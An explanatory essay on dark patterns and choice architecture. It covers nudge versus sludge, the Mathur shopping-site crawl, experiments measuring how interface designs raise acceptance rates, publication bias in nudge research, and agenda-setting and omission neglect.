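# Dark patterns and choice architecture: steering choices without false claims

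## What it means to steer a choice without a false claim

Choice architecture is everything about how options are presented that can affect which one a person picks, including what the list contains, what comes first, how large the buttons are, how much work each answer takes, and what happens if the person does nothing. Because people respond to all of these, a shop, an employer or a government can change what they choose without changing prices or quality or saying anything untrue. When a website or app does this for its owner's benefit and against the user's interest or intention, the design is called a dark pattern. Designers, computer scientists, economists and lawyers have studied dark patterns since about 2010, and lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written rules against some of them.

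A hypothetical online newspaper offers a reader three options as her free trial is about to end. She can pay $96 for a year, pay $10 a month, or switch to a free edition with five articles a month. The three buttons are the same size, none is preselected, and every sentence on the page is true. The newspaper wants more annual subscribers, and it can try to get them in four ways without making a false claim.

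The newspaper could take the free edition off the page. Readers could still reach it through a link in the help section, but the option set (the alternatives the reader sees) would shrink to two ways of paying. The newspaper could also add a decoy, an option that it expects nobody to buy and includes only to make another one look better, such as a year without the mobile app for $95.

Or it could keep all three options and move the annual plan to the top. If that is the only change and more readers then choose the annual plan, the increase is an order effect.

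The newspaper can also set a default, which is what happens if the reader does nothing. It can tell her that her trial will continue as an annual subscription on 1 June unless she chooses otherwise. The newspaper makes that statement true by charging her card.

Finally, it can make refusal laborious. She can say yes with one tap, but to say no she must enter a password, answer a page of questions about her reasons, and phone during office hours. Friction is the steps, time and attention that an option requires of the person who wants it. A design has an asymmetric presentation if it makes one answer easier to see or give than its opposite. The newspaper would probably judge all of these changes by the acceptance rate, which is the share of people shown the choice who take the option the designer favours.

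### Nudge, sludge and dark pattern

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous with their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a feature of the choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably while forbidding nothing and leaving economic incentives roughly unchanged. It must also be cheap and easy to avoid. The standard example is enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to benefit the chooser, and Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, restated the aim as helping people to choose better "as judged by themselves".

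The same editorial called nudging for bad ends "sludge". Thaler told Quartz, in *sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, that the two marks of sludge are friction and bad intentions. Sunstein's definition requires only that the friction be excessive or unjustified. A university that requires a distressed student to get a referral from a family doctor before she can see a counsellor may have no bad intentions, but it has still produced sludge by Sunstein's definition.

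The term "dark pattern" comes from design practice. In a July 2010 blog post, the British designer Harry Brignull distinguished bad design caused by laziness or mistakes from design carefully crafted, with a good grasp of psychology, to trick users into doing things they would not otherwise do. *Dark Patterns* (Brignull, 2010) lists airlines that add insurance to the basket unasked, mailing lists that require a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe, and supermarkets that prevent price comparison by selling goods in bundles of different sizes. Brignull said he was interested in respectable businesses rather than outright scams, which he thought were clumsy and easy to spot.

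The same mechanism can fall under more than one of these terms. Brignull made the point about defaults a year later, in *Dark Patterns*, an article for the web magazine A List Apart. People tend to stick with whatever a form has preselected. An honest designer preselects the option that is safest for the user, or preselects nothing and asks for an explicit answer, while a less honest one preselects whatever makes the business money. Both kinds of preselection work through the same psychology but benefit different parties. Sludge, by contrast, refers to the obstacle itself, whoever gains from it. So the newspaper's phone-only cancellation is both sludge and a dark pattern, its automatic annual renewal is a dark pattern with little sludge in it, and the university's referral rule is sludge without being a dark pattern.

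Some laws and writers use "deceptive design" or "deceptive pattern" instead of "dark pattern". Brignull's website, once darkpatterns.org, is now deceptive.design, according to the biography *Dr Harry Brignull* on Deceptive Patterns. He uses "deceptive" broadly, but in *A primer on design industry terminology* he warns that American lawyers do not, because the word has a narrow meaning in federal law. Another reason to use the word carefully is that *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) defines deceiving users as only one of the field's methods, alongside covert manipulation and coercion.

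### Where a rule against lying runs out

Suppose the newspaper's only rule for its subscription page were that every statement must be true. The rule would prohibit false claims such as a fake countdown timer, which anyone can test by waiting for it to run out. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) reports a 60-minute countdown on the fashion site justfab.com for an offer that remained valid after the hour was up.

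True statements that imply something false are harder to catch than false ones. The shop sportsmansguide.com signed people up for an annual membership that they could "cancel anytime", but only by telephoning customer service, a condition stated in the terms of service. Someone who has just joined with a few clicks will expect to cancel the same way, though the shop never promised that. In his piece for A List Apart, Brignull described a credit-rating service whose form explained why it asked for a card number. The explanation began with verifying identity, and only customers who kept reading learned that the company would bill them every month. He thought the wording avoided legal trouble.

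A rule against lying can be extended to cover these cases, but then a copywriter can no longer apply it just by checking facts. Someone has to decide what readers will conclude from a sentence, which readers count, and how carefully they ought to read. American consumer law takes this approach with its "reasonable consumer" standard.

A rule against false claims does not cover a layout that makes no statement. The florist 1800flowers.com preselected its largest bouquet. A customer who accepted it need not have believed anything false, since the page showed her the flowers and the price, but she may have spent more than she would have if the cheapest had been preselected. A preselected option may sometimes imply a recommendation, but that is much harder to argue about friction. The lingerie shop savagex.com told customers before they joined that they would have to phone to cancel, and this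 candid disclosure made cancelling no easier. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) says more generally that obstruction and forced action, two staples of dark pattern catalogues, "can be entirely truthful with users".

The line between steering a choice with and without a false claim is not sharp. On greenfingers.com, the option to decline marketing emails worked but appeared in grey. Web users have learned to read grey as "unavailable", so the colour gave them the false belief that they could not decline, although no text said so.

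### The crawl of 11,000 shops

Evidence on how common such designs are, and how many depend on lying, was mostly anecdotal until Mathur and colleagues built software to find them. They began with a ranking of 361,102 popular websites, used a commercial classifier to pick out the shops, and kept those in English. A program then searched the shops for product pages and found 53,180 on 11,286 sites. A second program selected a size or colour, put the product in the cart and went on towards the checkout, saving the text at each step and stopping before payment. This produced about 13 million fragments of text. After removing duplicates, the researchers used an algorithm to group similar fragments into 10,277 clusters, then read through the clusters for dark patterns.

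They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, or about 11% of the shops, and popular shops were more likely to have them. Low-stock messages were the most common (632), followed by countdown timers (393) and notices of other customers' activity (313).

The team revisited the sites every four hours for five days and inspected the code behind the changing messages to find out which were false. They counted a timer as deceptive if it reset while the same offer was still running, or if the offer remained available after the timer ran out. By that standard, 157 timers were deceptive. The team also found 29 deceptive activity notices, many of them produced by a random number generator, and 17 deceptive stock messages. In all, Mathur and colleagues counted 234 deceptive instances on 183 sites, roughly one in eight of the patterns they had found.

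The 234 are a minimum count of false claims, and the other seven in eight may not all have been honest. The monitoring covered only messages whose content changes, and the researchers set aside activity notices that came from a shop's own server because they could not see how the server produced them. When they classify patterns by type, they also use "deceptive" more broadly, to include misleading statements and omissions, and they describe most of what they found as covert, deceptive or information-hiding.

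The count of layouts is also a minimum, and probably further below the true number, because the software analysed text and hardly covered size, colour or position. The crawl therefore cannot show the ratio of false claims to silent steering on shopping sites, and its list of shops dates from 2018. Even so, the text search often found two types that the researchers do not class as deceptive. One is confirmshaming, where the button for refusing carries words like "No thanks, I like paying full price" (169 instances). The other is pressured selling, which includes preselecting a more expensive version of the product (67). Together they total 236, about as many as all the instances the team could show to be deceptive.

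### When steering is wrong

If truthfulness does not settle whether a design is fair, another test is needed. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar reviewed 19 definitions of "dark pattern" in academic papers and legal texts and found no concern common to all of them. Eight of the definitions leave out the designer's role, and ten mention neither benefit nor harm. They offer four perspectives from which a design can be objectionable, rather than another definition. These are the user's welfare, the welfare of society, the aims of existing regulation, and the user's autonomy. They separately list attributes that describe how a design works. Critics often treat two of these, concealment and unequal burdens, as tests in their own right.

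The most familiar complaint is that a design harms users' welfare. On this view, a design fails if it serves the designer and leaves the user with less money, privacy, time or attention. The newspaper's automatic annual renewal harms a reader who opens two articles a month but not one who reads it every morning. Measuring the overall harm would require knowing what readers would have wanted if they had seen a different page, and it is unclear which page should be the baseline. Preferences are unstable, and all marketing shapes them to some degree.

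Someone who cares about autonomy doesn't need to do that calculation. On this view, people have a right to act on their own reasons, and a design is wrong if it leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, or if it hides a choice they should have or makes it harder. This test fits most of the complaints in the literature, and European law has adopted a version of it. Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act*, sort 59 known dark patterns under three kinds of autonomy violation that the Act prohibits. But the test is too broad. Automatic pension enrolment also leads people to an outcome that many would not have reached unprompted, so on a strict reading it fails along with the newspaper.

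Concealment alone does not separate the pension default from the shopping sites' tactics, even though an employer can announce the default openly. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, but others think it can be done in plain sight, and the shopping sites offer good examples. A button that insults the shopper is easy to see, and savagex.com concealed nothing about its telephone line, so a test based only on concealment would find nothing wrong with the phone call. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) defines dark patterns as working "covertly or overtly". Concealment still makes steering worse, and sometimes, as with a decoy, it is the only thing wrong with it.

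The remaining criterion is unequal treatment of the options, which, unlike the others, an outsider can check from the screen. If joining takes one tap and leaving takes a phone call, anyone can count the steps without knowing what the user wants. Unequal treatment is not sufficient alone, because some inequalities protect people. A program that asks twice before deleting all of someone's photographs makes only deletion harder, and few users would want that changed.

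The two wider perspectives include effects that a focus on the single user leaves out. A game may persuade a player to invite everyone she knows. She may be content with the bargain, but her friends get unwanted messages. Hidden fees make prices harder for every shopper to compare and hurt honest sellers. The regulatory perspective is based on current law, which makes its standards easier to measure but does not explain why anyone should care about them.

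### If no layout is neutral

The newspaper may object that every page steers, so its page is no worse than any other. Something has to come first on a list, and something has to happen if the reader does nothing. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, in *Choice Architecture*, imagine a director of school catering who discovers that children eat more of the food at eye level and at either end of the line. She cannot avoid choosing an arrangement, because the food has to go somewhere. Rabin, in a summary of *Nudge*, writes that the question is how to engage in choice architecture, not whether to.

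No layout is neutral, but that does not make all layouts equally slanted. We can still compare two pages by how strongly each one favors a particular choice.

The first comparison is of symmetry, meaning whether yes and no take the same number of steps and have equally visible buttons. *Towards an Understanding of Dark Pattern Privacy Harms* (2021) proposes a similar measure of how dark a pattern is, based on the effort a user must exert to avoid or overcome it. Brignull's article compares three versions of a form asking permission to send marketing messages. In the first, the boxes are clearly labelled and empty, so a person who ignores them receives nothing. The second makes her pick an answer before she can continue. The third words one box as a double negative and the other plainly, so she gives some permission whether she ignores both boxes or ticks both. None of the three is neutral,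 but the third is clearly the unfair one.

Options cannot always be presented symmetrically, because only one can come first. When some inequality is unavoidable, or someone defends it as useful, the question is whom it serves. The catering director who puts fruit at eye level can defend that to the children's parents, and the designers of the program that asks twice before deleting photographs can defend that to the person who owns them. The newspaper would have to explain to its readers why they can join with a tap but have to call to leave. It may have a good reason, but if the only reason is that fewer people leave that way, the inequality serves the newspaper.

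This question is about a design's effects, regardless of anyone's motives. Brignull noted that some businesses arrive at dark patterns by accident and then grow used to the revenue. Many companies choose designs by A/B testing, in which they show two versions of a page to different groups of visitors and keep whichever gets more acceptances. The confusing form will tend to win such a test because some people accept without meaning to. A company that keeps the winner every time can end up with a page full of dark patterns that no employee intended to design.

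## Measuring how far a design changes what people choose

To find out whether a design steers people, researchers randomly assign them to a plain version of a page or a suspect one and compare the acceptance rates. Because assignment is random, the two groups should differ only by chance, apart from the page they see. Suppose the newspaper shows its plain subscription page to 1,000 readers and a page that makes refusing laborious to another 1,000. If 100 readers buy the annual plan on the plain page and 160 buy it on the laborious one, the acceptance rate rises from 10% to 16%, a difference of 6 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.6. With groups this large, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 9 points.

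The newspaper can use the difference in percentage points to work out how many extra subscriptions the design brings in, here 60 per thousand readers. The ratio is more useful to someone judging a subscription after the fact. If the laborious page put off nobody who would have subscribed on the plain one, about 100 of its 160 subscribers would have subscribed anyway, so the design accounts for the other 60, or 37.5%. Once the ratio passes 2, most of the acceptances are due to the design. But ratios look dramatic when hardly anyone accepts the plain version. A rise from 1% to 2% has a ratio of 2, although the design wins over only one person in a hundred, while a rise from 60% to 90% wins over thirty and has a ratio of 1.5.

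### The identity-theft experiments

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports the best-known measurements, from two experiments on representative samples of American consumers. In the first, nearly 2,000 people answered what they thought was a privacy survey. The researchers then told them they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection plan, which was fictitious. The plan was described as free for six months, then billed monthly at $2.99 for some participants and $8.99 for others. To make the bill believable, the researchers said they had worked out participants' mailing addresses from their internet connections and zip codes.

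People in the control group could click "accept" or "decline". People in the mild version could accept, which the page marked as recommended, or see "other options". Anyone who went on to decline had to pick a sentence saying that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then give a reason. The aggressive version added several screens of information about identity theft and made people wait ten seconds on each one. It ended by asking whether they were sure they wanted to decline, so answering "no" meant accepting the plan.

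In the control group, 11.3% accepted. The mild version raised that by 14.5 points to 25.8%, about 2.3 times the control rate. The aggressive version raised it by 30.6 points to 41.9%, about 3.7 times the control rate. Tripling the price made no detectable difference.

The second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, tested the patterns separately to see which ones worked. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal were the most effective. Loaded language and messages about how many other people had joined worked moderately well. Messages telling people to act now had no effect. Luguri and Strahilevitz also widened the price gap, to $8.99 against $38.99 a month, and again found that price did not matter where they had used dark patterns, so they concluded that the design of the choice was driving people's decisions.

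In a draft from August 2019, Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed turning the ratio into a legal rule. A design that more than doubles the acceptance rate of a neutral one would be unlawful in itself, since the design was more likely than not the reason any given customer accepted. Both the mild and the aggressive versions would be unlawful under this rule. An advantage of the proposal is that a regulator can run the same experiment a company runs. But the rule depends heavily on the neutral design's acceptance rate, since no design can double a rate that is already above 50%. Luguri and Strahilevitz conceded that the rule would miss some bad designs and wanted a balancing test alongside it.

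### Why the mild version can pay better

The aggressive version signed up 41.9% of people, compared with 25.8% for the mild version and 11.3% for the plain one, so a company that cared only about acceptances should choose the aggressive one. How people felt afterwards might change the company's mind. Participants who saw the aggressive version reported a worse mood than those in the other groups, and more of them abandoned the survey partway. Mood was about the same after the mild version as after the plain one. Luguri and Strahilevitz describe the reaction to the aggressive version as a powerful backlash and say that mild dark patterns "usually" produce none.

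The mild version more than doubles sales with little loss of goodwill. The aggressive version sells another 161 plans per thousand people, but it angers customers, including many of the 581 who refuse and might have bought something else later. If that anger costs the company more than the 161 plans earn, the mild version is more profitable. This is likely for a bank or newspaper that depends on renewals, and much less likely for a seller who doesn't expect repeat customers. The experiment could not test this because participants had no second chance to buy. Still, it gave Luguri and Strahilevitz a reason to think the law should focus most on the subtler designs, because customers' anger already helps deter companies from using the aggressive ones.

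### Whether people wanted what they accepted

A higher acceptance rate shows that a design changed what people did, but not that they ended up with something they did not want. Effective advertising also raises acceptance. Bogliacino, Peijsachowicz and colleagues make this objection to the identity-theft experiments in *Testing for Manipulation*. They designed an EU-funded experiment to avoid this problem, with 7,430 participants from Spain, Italy, Germany, Poland, Bulgaria and Sweden.

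Participants first stated the smallest monthly discount for which they would let an entertainment service share their data with third parties. They then chose between a package that kept their data private and a cheaper one that shared it. The researchers set the discount €2.50 below each person's stated minimum. Anyone who took the cheaper package therefore contradicted their stated preference and earned one point instead of ten, with each point worth half a euro.

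One dark pattern hid the data sharing behind a click on three dots. Another added a message urging people to take an offer prepared "just for you" rather than waste time looking for something to watch. A third used the same message with a picture matched to the participant's personality, such as a group of friends in front of the television for an extrovert. The researchers also varied how much thought people gave the decision. They paid some participants to explain their choice in writing, and paid the others an amount that fell with every second they took.

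| Version of the page | Inconsistent choices, people paid to explain | Inconsistent choices, people under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.8% | about 45% |
| Data sharing hidden | +12.3 points | +5.8 points |
| Emotional message | +6.0 points | +4.2 points |
| Emotional message with matched picture | +9.8 points | +5.5 points |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the emotional message's effect under time pressure, although the researchers used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. Adding the matched picture did not significantly increase the effect of the message alone.

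The effects are much smaller than those of the identity-theft experiments. Hiding the data sharing raised the inconsistency rate from 37.8% to about 50%, a ratio of 1.3, which would be lawful under the doubling rule. Some of the gap is due to the starting points, since a dark pattern can confuse fewer additional people when many are already confused. More than a third of people contradicted themselves on the plain page, even with time to think and money at stake. That page was itself hard to follow because it gave one price by the year and the other by the quarter.

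The measure also assumes that people's answers to a question about discounts show what they want, and that a later choice contradicting those answers is a mistake. Some participants may have changed their minds when they saw a realistic offer. In a follow-up to the identity-theft work, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants to set a video streaming site's privacy controls to protect their privacy as much as possible. Several common dark patterns still led people to give up information, even when they understood the task, so a change of mind cannot explain the result.

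### Whether people believed they would have to pay

Luguri and Strahilevitz took the finding that price did not matter as a sign of how powerful the designs were. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, suspect instead that participants never believed they would be charged. The plan began with six free months, and the bill was supposed to go to an address that the survey had guessed. People who thought accepting was free would have had little reason to consider the price.

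Zac and colleagues came closest to replicating the identity-theft study, and they made the cost harder for participants to dismiss. They recruited 2,500 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, and analysed data from 2,252. Participants reviewed a website for an invented investment product called BeanStocks and were then offered the chance to invest at least £10 in it. Anyone who clicked "proceed to payment" reached a realistic payment page and had to choose an amount or cancel. The experiment stopped there, before anyone entered full card details.

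Zac and colleagues compared a plain offer with three dark patterns. One showed the reject button in pale grey, another shamed people for refusing, and the third made the offer harder to get out of than to accept. Taken together, the dark patterns raised acceptance both at the offer and on the payment page. The effects of shaming and obstruction weakened on the payment page, while the grey button's effect persisted most. The researchers interpret the loss of acceptances after obstruction as a kind of backlash, which fits the bad mood that the aggressive version caused in the American study.

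The design still steers people when the price is more believable, but the effect shrinks when they have to act a second time. This matters most for sites that already store a customer's card, where a single click completes the purchase. The size of the effect also depends on which design the researchers treat as neutral. In the neutral BeanStocks offer, the reject button was bright red and the accept button was green. The study therefore measured the effect of changing the reject button from red to grey, and a comparison with two buttons of the same colour might have given a different result.

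### Urgency, highlighting and second thoughts

Results differ between studies on which patterns work. Messages urging people to hurry did not help sell the identity-theft plan, but *Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2022) found that they did have an effect. The experiment recruited 1,342 people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They read about red yeast rice, a supplement sold as a way to lower cholesterol, and rated their urge to buy it from one to seven. The average was 3.78 in the control group, which saw an unrelated product recommendation instead of a dark pattern. It was 4.22 for people told that only five were left, 4.31 for those told that the item was in high demand, and 4.38 for those who read a customer testimonial. All three differences from the control group were statistically significant but small, at roughly a fifth to a quarter of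 a standard deviation.

Participants in that experiment couldn't buy anything, and feeling a slightly stronger urge to buy is very different from paying. The product may also matter. A supplement can sell out, but a digital protection plan has no obvious reason to, so a warning to act now is less believable for the plan. The identity-theft result is better evidence of what people do when they have to accept or refuse an offer, but we can't assume it applies to concert tickets or hotel rooms.

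The evidence on highlighting one option is mixed too. The grey reject button was the most effective pattern in the BeanStocks experiment. In a second experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues, people chose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries. Highlighting one of the pair did not reliably increase inconsistent choices, but an emotional message did. A grey button can look disabled, whereas highlighting one lottery leaves the other readable, so the two designs may have little in common except that both are classed as dark patterns.

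The studies also disagree on whether making people pause protects them. Bogliacino and colleagues showed some participants a summary of their choice and asked them to confirm it. This lowered inconsistent choices by 0.1 to 3.5 points, but none of the reductions was distinguishable from zero. Telling people that their data had been used to tailor the offer made no significant difference either. On the BeanStocks site, by contrast, many people who had accepted the offer backed out at the payment page. Sin and colleagues tried postponing the purchase, asking people to reflect on it, and distracting them. The urge to buy fell after each intervention, but in comparisons between groups, only some interventions worked better than none, depending on the dark pattern. Some of the fall may come from asking people the same question twice.

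Being asked for money on a payment page gives people a new reason to think about their decision, while a confirmation box only requires them to repeat a click they have just made. This could explain why only the payment page had much effect, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Who is most affected

If dark patterns mostly affected people with little education or money, the law could concentrate on protecting them. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to mild dark patterns, though the difference was smaller for aggressive ones. This suggests that the designs that provoke the fewest complaints also have the most effect on the people least able to spot them.

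Zac and colleagues expected the same result but did not find it. Neither income nor education made a significant difference to how strongly the dark patterns worked. Older people were slightly more susceptible at the moment of the offer, but the effect of age varied by design. Shaming and the grey button worked better on older participants, while obstruction worked less well on them, perhaps because they were more patient. These estimates were imprecise, and the oldest group was less affected by shaming and the grey button than the next-oldest group. Financial literacy gave no protection either. If anything, people who knew more about finance were more affected at the payment page, possibly because they were interested in an investment product.

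The two studies used different countries, products and ways of recruiting people, so their results could both be correct. The British null result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because showing that a design affects one group more than another takes far more participants than showing that it works at all. An experiment with a few hundred people per version can easily miss a moderate difference. The British study is good evidence that educated and well-off people are susceptible, but much weaker evidence that they are as susceptible as other people.

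Bogliacino and colleagues treated vulnerability as a matter of circumstances, such as being in a hurry. On the page without dark patterns, people under time pressure made more inconsistent choices than people paid to explain themselves. Adding dark patterns then raised the error rate less among the hurried people. They still made at least as many mistakes as the other group on nearly every version of the page, so the smaller increase doesn't mean they were less vulnerable. A regulator concerned with how many people end up with the wrong product needs the error rate itself as well as the increase.

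### How far to trust published effects

Nudges rely on many of the same mechanisms as dark patterns and have been studied much more, but researchers have had to sharply lower their estimates of how much nudges change behavior. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. By the usual conversion, an effect of that size would raise an acceptance rate of 20% to about 35%.

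Journals and researchers prefer positive results. If ten teams test a weak nudge on small samples, one or two will find a large effect by chance, and those results are the most likely to be published. An average of the published studies then overstates the nudge's effect. One sign of this bias is that effects are larger in small studies than in large ones. Mertens and colleagues found this pattern in their own data and judged the bias to be moderate.

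Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same studies in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They fitted many statistical models of how results might be selected for publication and averaged them, giving more weight to those that explained the data better. The estimated effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would raise an acceptance rate of 20% to about 21%.

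The paper's title claims more than the analysis supports. The average effect was near zero across reminders, labels, defaults and cafeteria layouts, but Maier and colleagues acknowledged that the effects varied enough for some nudges to work. Any correction for missing studies can also only estimate their results from the published ones.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) used the full records of two large "nudge units" that run trials for American government bodies, so the trials had not been filtered by result. Across 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or 8% over the control groups. Comparable trials in academic journals averaged 8.7 points, or 33%. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges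 themselves.

The same filter could be inflating the published effects of dark patterns. This is somewhat less of a concern for the experiments described here, because they are large, and because Bogliacino and colleagues and Zac and colleagues registered their plans in advance and then published results that went against their expectations. Company secrecy may also bias the published effects downward. Luguri and Strahilevitz suspect that firms have run many such tests and keep the results to themselves, and a firm has little reason to publicise a confusing page that sells well.

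The 1.4-point effect in government trials is a poor guide to dark patterns, because nudge units mostly reworded letters and emails, rarely changed a default, and never made people sit through several timed screens before they could refuse. But for a mild change of wording or colour, it is a more sensible first guess than the doubling in the identity-theft experiment, where the mild version combined a recommended button, a hidden refusal, shaming and a demand for reasons.

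## Checking which options were left out

Leaving an option off the list can change the outcome even if the chooser is perfectly rational and every description she reads is accurate. Shaming a customer or greying out a button, by contrast, works only if people respond to it, and how strongly they respond is disputed.

Suppose a charity director has to pick a venue for an annual conference from a list drawn up by her events manager. Five venues are available. If she knew about all of them, she would rank the university first, then the town hall, the museum, the hotel and the racecourse. The manager wants the hotel because he collects loyalty points there. He shows her only the hotel and the racecourse, with correct prices and accurate photographs. She picks the hotel, which she prefers to the racecourse but would have ranked fourth out of the five.

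By choosing which two venues to show, the manager can get her to pick any of the five except the racecourse, since every other venue has something below it in her ranking. If she insists on seeing three, he can no longer get the hotel, because only one venue is worse. The best he can do against her wishes is the museum, listed with the hotel and the racecourse. In general, someone who must show k options out of n can bring about any of the chooser's top n − k + 1. A minimum length therefore protects her well when there are five venues and poorly when there are a hundred, where a list of ten still lets the manager get anything in her top 91. (Adding decoys is a separate tactic.)

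### When the chooser knows what is missing

If the director hears about the university, she can ask for it. Other choosers know which option was left out but still can't have it, because only one party can make proposals. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled this for public spending. An official such as a school superintendent, whom they call the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fallback level that the law set in advance.

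Suppose a single voter has an ideal budget of v and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback budget is q, she will accept a proposal x that is no further from v than q is, or |x − v| ≤ |q − v|. When q is below v, she will accept anything from q to 2v − q, so a setter who wants the largest possible budget will propose 2v − q.

If her ideal is 40 and the fallback is 10, refusing leaves her 30 below her ideal, so she will accept up to 30 above it, and the setter can get 70. (At exactly 70 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume she then votes yes.) The worse the fallback, the more the setter can get. With a fallback of 0 she will accept up to 80, and with 25 only up to 55. Once the fallback reaches 40, the setter can't get her to accept anything higher.

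The formula requires her to dislike departures from her ideal equally in both directions, but the main result does not. Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it in either direction. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget the setter can get a majority to approve, and usually raises it.

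They illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Under cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend. If it is bad enough, the approved plan can be so expensive that every voter would prefer a cheaper one, but only the department can propose one. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before Congress, could increase spending. It was meant to cut waste by making agencies justify their programmes from scratch every few years. But if the alternative to an agency's proposal is no budget at all, a legislature that values the agency's work may approve more than it would have otherwise.

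The model assumes that the setter knows what the voters want, which helps him, and that he cannot change the fallback, which limits him. A business often can change the fallback. The newspaper decides what its free edition contains, so it can make the paid plans look better by cutting the free allowance from five articles to none. Competition limits this power, because a reader who can get similar news elsewhere doesn't have to fall back on the free edition.

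Thinking ahead may not help much either. In a legislature that votes on amendments one after another, members can vote strategically, giving up their favourite now to avoid something worse later. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) argues that even when everyone votes this way, whoever sets the agenda has more influence than many theorists had thought, because they had considered only one type of agenda and parliamentary practice allows a wider range.

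### How little people notice

The director might protect herself by noticing that the list looks short. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) provides the classic evidence that people are bad at this. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. The one in the paper showed why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems".

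Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three of the six named branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 failures to start a car belonged to each branch on their diagram. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything. Students who noticed the missing branches should have added those branches' share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report the results in *Facts vs. Fears*, along with those from a repeat of the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

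| Readers | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the pruned tree | "All other" if nothing had been overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students shifted most of the missing share to the remaining branches. When the tree left out the starting and ignition systems, they blamed the battery for 43% of failures instead of 26%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

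Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people. That is a little harsh, because on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved about 16%. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. Still, the mechanics gave far too little weight to the ignition branch missing from the diagram, even though they repair ignition systems for a living.

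Readers may have assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994) examined this credibility explanation for the shortfall in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, along with ambiguity and the difficulty of thinking of unlisted causes. Trusting the person who drew the diagram would be reasonable if that person were honest, but the same trust would leave readers exposed to someone who omitted causes to mislead them.

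Consumer researchers call the failure to notice missing information "omission neglect." In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans, far more than took part in the fault-tree experiments, whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and only one side's arguments.

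People who had read only one side felt as well informed and as competent to decide as the control group, and they were more confident (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale). In the control group, 55% recommended merging. That share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the case for merging and 32 points lower among those who had read only the case against.

Gehlbach and colleagues then showed half of the one-sided readers the missing arguments. The researchers expected first impressions to stick, and about two-thirds of these readers did keep their original recommendation. But enough switched to largely reverse the effect of the one-sided reading, and as a group they favoured merging about as often as the control group. The participants had nothing at stake, though, and the researchers had withheld arguments rather than options.

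Research on opportunity cost neglect, the tendency to overlook what else one could do with the same money, is closer to the case of a missing option, but its findings are less settled. The meta-analysis *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2025) notes that some experiments found no effect or the opposite effect.

Sah, in *Missing product information doesn't bother consumers as much as it should*, summarises experiments in which people were too forgiving of deliberate omissions unless something strongly flagged them. In theory, they should have treated missing information as bad news, since a seller with something good to report would report it. Noticing a gap doesn't always help, either. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) write in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that people who detect missing information often fill it in with guesses, which then make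 them more confident.

### The case for a short list

The events manager could reply that the director hired him to shorten lists. Checking every venue in the city would take her weeks, and a good selection saves her the work. This is a strong defence, and it doesn't depend on any psychological theory about long lists.

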